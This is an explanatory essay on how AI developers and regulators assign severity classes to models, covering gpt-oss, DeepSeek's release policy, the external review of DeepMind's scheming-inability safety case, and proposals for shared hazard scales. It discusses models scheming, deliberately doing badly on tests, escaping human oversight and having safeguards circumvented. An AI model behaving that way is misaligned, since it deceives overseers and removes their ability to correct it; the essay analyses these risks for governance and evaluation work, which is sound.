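Extra spending may achieve less than this in practice. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, none of the extra methods it tried raised the score by more than four points. A developer could still publish the budget at which it thinks the severity class would change, so that outsiders could judge whether anyone with that much money might try.

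### What gpt-oss added to existing models

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, asking whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered version.

OpenAI altered its own model to make it more dangerous but did not do the same to the models it was compared with. The comparison was strict in this respect, because OpenAI probably underestimated what attackers could already get from the other models.

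However, the models used for comparison changed during the assessment. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. OpenAI reports that these two were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly improve on the best open models. The new releases made gpt-oss look less risky, although it was no less capable than before.

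If every developer compares its model with the latest release, the accepted level of danger can rise a little each time. Suppose two companies take turns releasing open models, and each considers an increase of up to 5 points on the biology test acceptable:

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first | 45 | 49 | 4 |
| Company B's first | 49 | 53 | 4 |
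| Company A's second | 53 | 57 | 4 |
| Company B's second | 57 | 61 | 4 |

Every release passes, but together they add 16 points and take open models past the High threshold of 60. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss. A rule against releasing High models would have stopped company B's second release. Company B would have had to report a 16-point increase if it had measured against a fixed baseline.

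Defenders of marginal risk can reply that withholding a model prevents no harm if equivalents exist. Suppose company A now has a model that also scores 61. If it keeps the model private, attackers will use company B's. A rule that ignored this would take away a model that researchers could have studied and security teams could have adapted and run on their own computers, without protecting anyone.

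The reply works for company A but not for company B, whose release made the difference. Company B could say that company A was about to release a similar model anyway. But company A could say the same about company B, and both predictions might come true only because each company acted on them. Two models with equal test scores also may not be equivalent, since, as Wallace and colleagues note, one may be easier to alter or less likely to invent facts.

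### Open-weight models in 2026

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If the lag held, open-weight models would have caught up with it by about July 2026, and their developers could no longer assume that the High threshold was far away.

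On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for classifying its models before release. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three classes, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

| Class | Ability in the area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
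| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Compare the risk with DeepSeek's red lines, reduce it, and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

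The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own teams, and can invite outside experts.

The L1 class is based on the argument that withholding a model prevents no harm if a stronger one is available. Its baseline changes when a stronger open model is released. For example, a model that scores 55 is L2 when the best open model scores 50. If another company then releases an open model that scores 58, the first model becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

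The red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and could serve as a fixed limit, but DeepSeek requires comparison with them only from L2 upwards. A model slightly weaker than the strongest open model could therefore be classed as L1 even if both were over a red line. DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that the company will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy has no fixed numerical limits, so how far these commitments restrict releases will depend on DeepSeek's experts.

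DeepSeek will also test each model without the filters that run on its servers before publishing the weights. This is more realistic than testing the filtered service, but OpenAI goes further by assuming an adversary who retrains the model.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, came out a week before the policy. It found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, which would apparently make it L1 in each. But Concordia AI warns that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy. When testers tried to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The testers used the model over the internet, so they did not measure what an adversary could do by retraining it.

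Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, propose a stricter approach. They would set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and test both the marginal risk and what an adversary could do with the weights. Each model falls into a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. Developers should also review periodically whether a series of small increases has changed the appropriate threshold.

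Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, and wider access over the internet followed. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to discover that it has classified a model too low, but the developer can act on that discovery only until it publishes the weights.

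## Gemini 2.5 Pro: outside reviewers set the class from deployment context

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers published their assessment of the argument in April 2026. DeepMind had not stated how dangerous the system would be if the argument were wrong, so the reviewers worked out a severity class, mainly from where Google's employees might use the model.

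### The argument and the review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes DeepMind's two-step argument. First, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is usable knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. Second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two, because it did poorly on tests of both. With this kind of argument, a developer doesn't have to prove that the model has no harmful aims, which would be harder.

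The reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

The outside reviewers judged Google DeepMind's argument by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsher than DeepMind intended. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* described the thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and said the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field.

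### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's general plan for preventing such harm, describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This includes the destruction of humanity and excludes any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash. The paper leaves society to decide everything in between.

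A company should not decide alone how many deaths other people must tolerate. But a safety case without a figure is very hard to prove wrong, because the company can always reply that a given accident was not severe enough to count. The reviewers thought that, until society agrees on a figure, DeepMind should state the scale of harm it had in mind, which critics could then dispute.

The reviewers supplied their own definition, which requires a single incident to cause losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. It closely follows a risk scale from the UK government's National Protective Security Authority. "Severe" is one of several bands on that scale, which explains the upper limit of 1,000 deaths. In an appendix the reviewers write "greater than 100", so they evidently meant to include worse incidents. Their threshold for deaths is lower than OpenAI's, which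 starts at thousands.

The choice of figure affects one of the reviewers' objections. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers gave two main counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code.

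Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold, so only the CrowdStrike case counts as severe. Both cases were also accidents. They show that severe harm can happen without stealth, but not that a saboteur could cause it without stealth.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The reviewers rated the same three factors that carmakers use under ISO 26262:

| Factor | Rating | Main reason |
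|---|---|---|
| Severity | Highest level | DeepMind set out to rule out severe harm, and a failure could disrupt Google's services worldwide |
| Exposure | Substantial, possibly high | The model might be used throughout Google |
| Controllability | Uncertain | Scheming is covert by definition, and human overseers miss things |

Exposure depends on what "internal deployment" means. DeepMind said that its safety case covered internal deployment, but did not say which teams would use the model or for what. The phrase could mean use within one research laboratory or across all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees run Search, Gmail, Google Cloud, and the Chrome and Android software that billions of people use.

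The reviewers considered exposure substantial on either reading, because DeepMind itself builds AI systems with worldwide effects. They added that a model used only in the laboratory might still reach other Google systems if the boundary between the laboratory and the rest of the company is weaker than the one between Google and the internet.

The reviewers did not put numbers on the factors, but the carmakers' table shows how much the phrase could matter. With severity at S3 and controllability at C3, exposure of E4 gives ASIL D, E3 gives ASIL C and E2 gives ASIL B. DeepMind could therefore have changed the system's class by a level or more just by stating who would use it.

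Google DeepMind later adopted the wide reading of internal deployment. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the term as release to Google employees for internal use. This version came out ten days before the date on the review, but the reviewers had worked from the previous one. The new version also has a category for high-risk internal deployment, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. However, DeepMind schedules its full assessment of a new model before the first release outside Google, so employees may already be using the model by then.

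The reviewers concluded that the system belonged in a high class. They wrote that a comparable combination of ratings would trigger the strictest requirements in cars or aircraft.

### The evidence DeepMind offered

The reviewers compared those requirements with the published safety case:

| Expected for a system in a high class | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| A precise description of the system and where it operates | Tests of the model, with few details of its tools, permissions or users |
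| A formal hazard analysis | Three threats described in prose, without structured severity ratings |
| Numerical targets for reducing risk | None |
| Several independent kinds of evidence | Almost entirely tests of the model's behaviour |
| An estimate of residual risk | None, although DeepMind listed many weaknesses in its own argument |

Some of these documents may exist inside DeepMind. The reviewers could assess only what the company had published.

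DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness also overlapped. Nine of them checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two weakly contradicted it.

To see why the count matters, suppose that each test has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is:

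- with eleven tests, 0.3^11, or about 1 in 560,000
- with three tests, 0.3^3, or about 1 in 37

The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tested tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use, where tools, stored memory and information in its instructions might make up for some of its weaknesses.

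They also doubted that any set of behavioural tests could be enough. Systems that can cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and according to the reviewers no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. If a system passes n independent tests drawn from real use, the highest failure probability p still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

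p ≈ 3 / n

Ten thousand tests without a failure would show only that the system fails less than about three times in 10,000. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion would take three billion such tests.

This calculation suits a part that fails at random better than it suits DeepMind's claim. A model that lacks an ability will fail however often it is tested, so repeating the same test adds little. The main doubts are whether the tests cover the right abilities and whether the model performed as well as it could. A model that understood its situation might deliberately do badly on a test of that understanding. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures to rule it out.

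### Would every model inside Google be in the top class?

The reviewers based severity on the harm DeepMind wanted to exclude and on what Google runs, exposure on Google's size, and controllability on the assumption that a scheming model would hide what it was doing. None of the three ratings depends on how capable Gemini 2.5 Pro is, so the same steps would put a much weaker model in the same class.

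The method therefore has some of the weakness of worst-case classification. Although it can distinguish between workplaces, it cannot separate two models used in the same one, so a developer could not use it to decide which of its models needs more study.

Setting the class from deployment context can still be an advantage when deciding how much evidence to require. Carmakers put unintended steering in ASIL D whether the steering program is simple or sophisticated, because they assign the class to the function. The reviewers also pointed out that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any scheming, and a weak model with wide permissions may be more likely to make a serious mistake than a strong one.

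The comparison with cars works only if the function is narrow, and "internal deployment" covers thousands of jobs. An assessor could rate each job separately. The following ratings are invented, and assume that hospitals rely on the company's cloud service:

| What the model does | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises notes of routine meetings | S0 | E4 | C1 | QM |
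| Suggests changes to cloud software, which an engineer reviews | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Changes settings on live cloud servers by itself | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Restarts cloud servers by itself, only during rare failures | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

The same model now has four different levels, and the company can see which jobs need the most evidence. The company can also lower a level by changing the job.

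A driver is not part of the car, so a carmaker can usually count the driver's reactions while leaving out its own safeguards. This is harder to do with the engineer in the second row, because Google's engineers work for the company that wants the lower level, and their review is one of its safeguards. If they approve hundreds of suggestions a day without reading them closely, the correct rating is C3 and the level is D.

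### How weak evidence can justify itself

The severity class determines how strong the evidence that a model cannot cause severe harm has to be. A developer can also use that evidence to argue for a lower class, since a model that cannot cause severe harm does not seem to belong in the top one. If the developer lowers the class first, weak evidence may then be enough.

Suppose tests leave a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. That is within the 10% limit for the bottom class but above the 0.01% limit for the top class.

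| Starting point | Class | Doubt allowed | Does the 5% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests suggest that the model is harmless | Bottom | 10% | Yes |
| The model works on systems whose failure could kill hundreds | Top | 0.01% | No |

The tests are identical, and the developer passes or fails depending on which step comes first.

The second order is right because a standard of proof is meant to protect people if the developer is mistaken. How carefully anyone checked DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro mattered only if the claim was wrong. In that case the harm could have been severe, so the claim needed the standard of proof for severe harm.

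DeepMind's current policy follows the first order. Its April 2026 framework counts a model that reaches none of the capability thresholds as acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The framework requires a safety case only once a model has reached one of the higher thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise described safety case reviews as a step for models that had reached them. The company therefore doesn't have to produce a safety case, its most careful argument, for a dangerous model that its tests wrongly cleared.

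DeepMind has taken some precautions against this. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the higher capability thresholds and tests models with extra tools and computation to bring out their abilities. In April 2026 it also added a lower class of thresholds for "significant" but not severe harm, which covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the threshold for these abilities when DeepMind cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control, so uncertainty counts towards the higher grade.

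Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, confirm that the lower class has lighter governance duties. DeepMind must assess the residual risk of a model in that class but does not have to write a safety case. In 2025 the company had treated stealth and situational awareness as necessary for severe harm. It can assign them to the lower class without contradiction, since a model with both abilities might need others to cause severe harm. But DeepMind gives no figure for either "significant" or "severe", so outsiders cannot check the boundary between them.

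### Ways out of the circle

One solution is to set the class before counting safeguards or evidence of inability. The assessor would assume that the model could do anything its permissions allow, and the developer would then have to prove any inability to the standard that class requires. DeepMind already excludes safeguards when it assesses what it calls inherent risk, but it counts the model's apparent lack of ability.

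Taken literally, this rule would put a spelling checker in the top class if it ran on an important server with wide permissions. This would be less of a burden than it sounds, because the developer could show that the program only returns a corrected word and cannot run commands, and an inspector could verify this from the design. It is harder to prove that a model lacks an ability when it is close to having it, or when the only evidence is that it failed some tests of that ability.

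A developer can also reduce what the model is allowed to do. If a model can read meeting notes but can't connect to cloud servers, its class can fall without any claim about its intelligence. Engineers know how to test access controls, and can do so without having to know whether the model is holding back. But, as the Hugging Face breach showed, the controls have to withstand the model's attempts to get past them as well as ordinary faults.

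*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes this wider view, applying three established safety analysis methods to a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. An assessor can examine each of these abilities without first determining whether the model can scheme.

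Evidence of inability should also expire. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months, but set no measurable condition that would end that coverage sooner. The reviewers noted that developers are trying to improve some of these abilities, since a model that understands its situation and plans well is also more useful. A new tool or a larger memory could therefore invalidate the argument before the four months are over.

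Finally, someone other than the developer could set the class. The reviewers recommend that outsiders make their own rating before comparing it with the developer's, so that the developer's view does not influence them. DeepMind's framework has no such step. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, considers the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

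These remedies will still matter when developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, describes six months of work involving hundreds of people. It concluded that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The developer of such a model has to rely on evidence about the model's aims or the company's controls, and could use either to argue for a lower class in the same circular way.

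Google DeepMind now assesses more than a model's abilities. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the risk of losing control of the model against the lower and higher thresholds separately. It also includes a broader assessment of that risk, with a list of key assumptions, and an assessment of the model's alignment.

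## Proposals for a common hazard scale

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each grade their models on their own scale. Nobody can reliably compare grades from different companies, and each company can revise its definitions. Since 2025, researchers and policymakers have proposed scales that all developers would share.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short US policy document from November, proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and that federal examiners work inside the leading companies. The document does not name its sponsor. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona called that month for "independent examiners in these companies" and pointed to the protections that the country built for nuclear weapons. Both ideas are central to the framework, so Kelly may be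 its sponsor.

### Federal levels and resident examiners

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the scale together with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish the levels within six months.

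Each company developing the most advanced models would have a team of examiners with full access to its facilities and models. They would review safeguards while the company was still building a model, as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Their authority would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions. Separate rules for military and intelligence uses would require independent testing before deployment. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

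The framework does not specify what the agencies would measure to assign a model to a level, or who would make the assignment. The examiners would check that the safeguards match the model's risk, but somebody has to determine that risk first. The framework is based on two existing systems, nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, which work quite differently.

### Nuclear facilities: measuring the material

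The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the serious effects of an accident could reach. For most facilities, the category depends on how much radioactive material is present. The department's 1992 standard, DOE-STD-1027, gives these limits for plutonium-239:

| Category | Reach of serious effects | Plutonium-239 in the facility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beyond the site | No set quantity; mainly large reactors |
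| 2 | Across the site | 900 grams or more |
| 3 | Close to the accident | 8.4 grams to under 900 grams |
| Below 3 | Minor | Under 8.4 grams |

The 900-gram limit applies only where a chain reaction is impossible. If a facility holds several isotopes, the operator divides the quantity of each by its limit and adds the results:

q₁/L₁ + q₂/L₂ + … ≥ 1

A laboratory with 5 grams of plutonium-239 has about 60% of the Category 3 limit. If it also has 50% of the limit for another isotope, the total is 110% and the laboratory is in Category 3.

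Assessors can then adjust the category for the material's form and location, since powder spreads more easily than solid metal. They ignore filters, alarms and other active safeguards, so an operator who wants a lower category has to remove material or make it harder to disperse, and an inspector can check both.

The quantity of material works as a measure of hazard because physicists can calculate the dose that people nearby would receive if some of it escaped. In 2011, new guidance for nuclear weapons sites raised the lower limit of Category 3 for plutonium-239 from 8.4 to 38.6 grams, largely because of newer dose calculations. A laboratory with 20 grams could drop out of the category without removing any plutonium. Like some of Anthropic's revisions, this one favoured operators, but outsiders could check the physics behind it.

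### What could replace the grams?

Training compute is the easiest quantity to count, but it predicts harm poorly, as the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 showed. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are more directly related to harm. But unlike a measurement of plutonium's mass, these scores depend on the testers' tools and prompts, and a model might deliberately do badly.

Another candidate, marginal risk, is closest to what a regulator wants to know about misuse, but Anthropic's long laboratory trial shows that measuring it can be slow and inconclusive. For accidents and loss of control, an inspector could count, for example, the servers a model can change without approval or the copies of it the company can run at once.

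Three invented systems show how much depends on the choice:

| System | Training compute | Success in simulated cyberattacks | Live servers it can change unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for writing and translation | 4 × 10^25 | 5% | 0 |
| Small programming model | 3 × 10^24 | 60% | 0 |
| Program that maintains a cloud service | 2 × 10^23 | 1% | 50,000 |

Each measure ranks a different system highest. The programming model is the most useful to a hacker, and the maintenance program could cause the worst accident. The writing model ranks highest only on compute, the easiest of the three measures to verify. A common scale would probably need a separate measure for each kind of hazard, with the required safeguards based on the highest result.

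The nuclear method of adding fractions does not work well for AI either. Radiation doses add up fairly predictably, but two abilities may be harmless separately and dangerous together. A model that can only design a virus, or only explain how to grow one, may be of little use to a terrorist. A model that can do both could be very useful, even if it scored just below the threshold for each ability.

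### Biology: grading the organism and the laboratory

Biologists use two scales. A risk group describes how dangerous an organism is, and a biosafety level describes the laboratory, its equipment and its working practices. In simplified form, the US versions are:

| Grade | Risk group | Biosafety level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not normally make healthy adults ill | Open bench and basic precautions |
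| 2 | Illness is rarely serious, and treatment often exists | Restricted access, with safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| 3 | Illness is serious or fatal, and treatment may exist | Inward airflow, with all open work in cabinets |
| 4 | Illness is likely to be serious or fatal, and treatment usually does not exist | Isolated laboratory with sealed cabinets or full-body suits |

An organism's risk group and the biosafety level required to work with it often have the same number, but they can differ. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in risk group 3. Under US guidance, staff can examine a patient's sample at biosafety level 2 if the work does not create droplets. They need level 3 to grow the bacterium because growing it exposes them to far more of it.

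For AI, the first grade would describe what a model can do with its refusals removed. The second would describe the safeguards around a particular deployment, and would depend on the first grade and on what the model is used for. A drug company's vetted chemists might use a powerful model with light filtering on a closed network, while a public chatbot built on that model would need much stricter filters. A regulator could grade the model once, and each company using it would then assess only its own deployment. Anthropic moved partly in this direction in 2024, when it stopped applying its AI Safety Levels to models and kept them for safeguards.

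Separate grades would also show why a requirement had changed. If the developer gives a model access to live servers, its deployment needs a higher level even though the model's own grade stays the same. With a single combined grade, an outsider could not tell whether the model had become more capable or had only received new permissions.

The separation is less clean for AI than for bacteria, because tools and further training can change a model's capabilities. US guidelines partly address this problem for modified organisms by having the assessor start from the parent organism's risk group and then consider whether the modification makes the organism more or less dangerous. An assessor could treat a retrained model the same way, as long as the company reported the retraining.

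Open-weight models are harder to fit into a common scale because nobody controls the conditions in which they are used. The assessor would have to assume the weakest safeguards any user might choose, so the model's own grade would determine whether the developer could publish it.

Biosafety levels mainly protect staff and the public from accidental infection. Separate rules in the United States aim to keep listed dangerous organisms and toxins away from people who might use them as weapons. AI developers worry about deliberate misuse at least as much as accidents, so safeguards modelled only on biosafety would miss much of the danger. Laboratories also try to keep their organisms inside, whereas AI developers make money by letting millions of people use their models.

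In its 2020 laboratory manual, the World Health Organization moved away from fixed biosafety levels, partly because people had assumed that an organism's risk group automatically determined the right one. The manual puts more emphasis on assessing the particular work. An AI scale could encourage the same mistake if each model were given a number and that number alone determined its safeguards.

### Tiers based on expected harm

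The Oxford memo *Risk Tiers*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in June 2025, takes a different approach. Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by expected harm and illustrate the idea with a matrix of probability and severity. A matrix of this kind might look as follows, with invented numbers and each cell showing expected deaths a year:

| Yearly probability | 10 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 100,000 deaths |
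|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The three cells with a value of 1 would be in the same tier. This lets a regulator compare very different dangers, but it hides that errors are easier to discover in some frequency estimates than in others. If an accident with 10 deaths is expected about once in ten years, several such accidents in two years would show that the estimate was too low. There is no such warning for an event expected once in 100,000 years, so a regulator may reasonably want stronger evidence for that estimate even when the expected harm is equal.

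Caputo and colleagues want developers to model deployment as well as capability, because both affect the probability of harm. The simplest version of such a model is:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

A model might give each attempt at a biological attack a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. If only vetted laboratories can use it, there might be one attempt in 100 years, for an expected harm of one death a year. If it is open to the public and there is one attempt a year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. The model could therefore be in different tiers depending on who can use it, even though its abilities are the same.

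When analysts cannot usefully estimate these numbers, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers through scenarios. One tier might describe a beginner who uses the model to make a known virus, and a higher tier might describe a trained team that uses it to design a new one. Experts can debate whether a model makes such a scenario realistic without having to agree on a probability. However, a model could cause similar harm in a way that no scenario describes.

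A tier based on expected harm also depends on the developer's promises about deployment. These promises could be made binding, as in the nuclear system, where a laboratory that avoids Category 3 by having little plutonium commits a violation if it exceeds the limit. A developer that received a lower tier because access to its model was restricted to vetted laboratories could likewise be required to keep that restriction until a new assessment was done.

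### Grading single safeguard failures

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed a narrower scale in November 2026. It grades individual jailbreaks rather than whole models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws and decide which to fix first.

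The forum's system rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give the user, how broad their scope is, and how easy they are to deploy. Developers could use such ratings to describe safeguard failures in the same terms, even while they classify their models differently.

### Who should assign the class?

A common scale would prevent a developer from redefining the classes, but a developer that graded its own model could still place it too low. Boeing did not write aviation's severity classes, yet it put MCAS in the wrong one. The main candidates for the job have different strengths:

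| Who assigns the class | Information | Incentive | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best, but has limited knowledge of attackers | A lower class saves money and time | Has the most specialists and computing power |
| Government agency | Has classified information about attackers, but needs the developer's help to study the model | Fears blame for a disaster, but may want the model for its own use | Has too few specialists today |
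| Private verifier | Sees what the law or its contract allows | Wants more work from the companies it grades | Few qualified firms exist |
| Resident federal examiner | Can watch development from inside | Gains nothing from a release, but may come to share the company's outlook | Needs a team at every major developer |

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to the Senate's leaders, calling for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They cited recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight, and they complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If that complaint is justified, even a well-designed scale would give poor results when the developer supplies all the evidence.

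The strongest case for government involvement is that agencies may have classified information about attackers. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that safety evaluations must draw on these agencies because their information may change the judgement about whether a model is safe to release. A developer can test whether its model helps with a certain kind of attack, but an intelligence agency may know that a group is already attempting one.

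Governments also have conflicting interests. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. An agency that wants to use a model soon has a reason to accept a lower class, while one that expects blame for any disaster has a reason to put every model in the highest class, which would recreate the problem with worst-case classification.

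Lack of capacity may be the more immediate obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, reviewed an earlier plan for federal oversight and found that its main requirements depended on methods and personnel that do not yet exist, including ways to evaluate severe risks, measures for loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. It expects these to take several years to develop. Six months may be enough to write descriptions of hazard levels, but probably not to develop reliable tests for them. Until then, examiners would have to rely largely on the developers' own tests.

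Congress has considered leaving much of the checking of AI developers to private organisations. Rep. Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes a draft bill under which CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, would license independent organisations to audit large developers and judge whether their safety frameworks achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same phrase in its definitions. Judging whether a framework meets this standard is different from placing each model on a scale that all developers share.

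A company that can choose its verifier will tend to prefer a lenient one, and verifiers know this. In an August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) therefore proposes starting with government examiners. Accredited private verifiers would assist them only once the market was strong enough to resist undue influence from the companies being checked. This order is sensible, but it burdens the government most at the beginning, when it has the fewest specialists.

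Resident examiners don't depend on repeat business, but they can still fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. An examiner inside an AI company would need the power to delay a release and the willingness to use it against people the examiner sees every day. The November framework gives examiners access to everything but does not specify what they could do if a company refused to change its safeguards.

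### The unpublished federal tests

In early August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced AI models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

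IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) recounts that officials shared high-level details with a few technology companies. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under freedom of information law to obtain the text. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

If NIST published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and some questions might help attackers. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the classes, the thresholds and the procedure for challenging a decision. Without that information, a smaller developer cannot prepare for an assessment, and outsiders cannot tell whether two companies met the same standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier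 AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to a government's severity classifications if outsiders cannot see how it reached them.

### Dividing the work

No single party has the information, incentives and capacity to assign severity classes, so it makes sense to divide the job. Agencies could write the scale, and the developer could supply the evidence and propose a class. A federal examiner would then grade the model without first seeing the developer's proposal, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended. If the examiner and developer disagreed, the higher class would apply until they resolved the disagreement.

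Suppose each of them has a 20% chance of placing a dangerous model too low and a 10% chance of placing a harmless one too high. If their errors are independent, the results are:

- both place a dangerous model too low: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%
- at least one places a harmless model too high: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

The second grader reduces the more dangerous error to a fifth but almost doubles the number of harmless models given unnecessary safeguards. The benefit also shrinks if both graders rely on the same tests, because a flaw in those tests would mislead both. The examiners would therefore need some tests of their own, and the developer would need a quick way to challenge a class that is too high. As a similar protection, Third Way proposes that decisions to block a model expire after a set time and be as reversible as possible.
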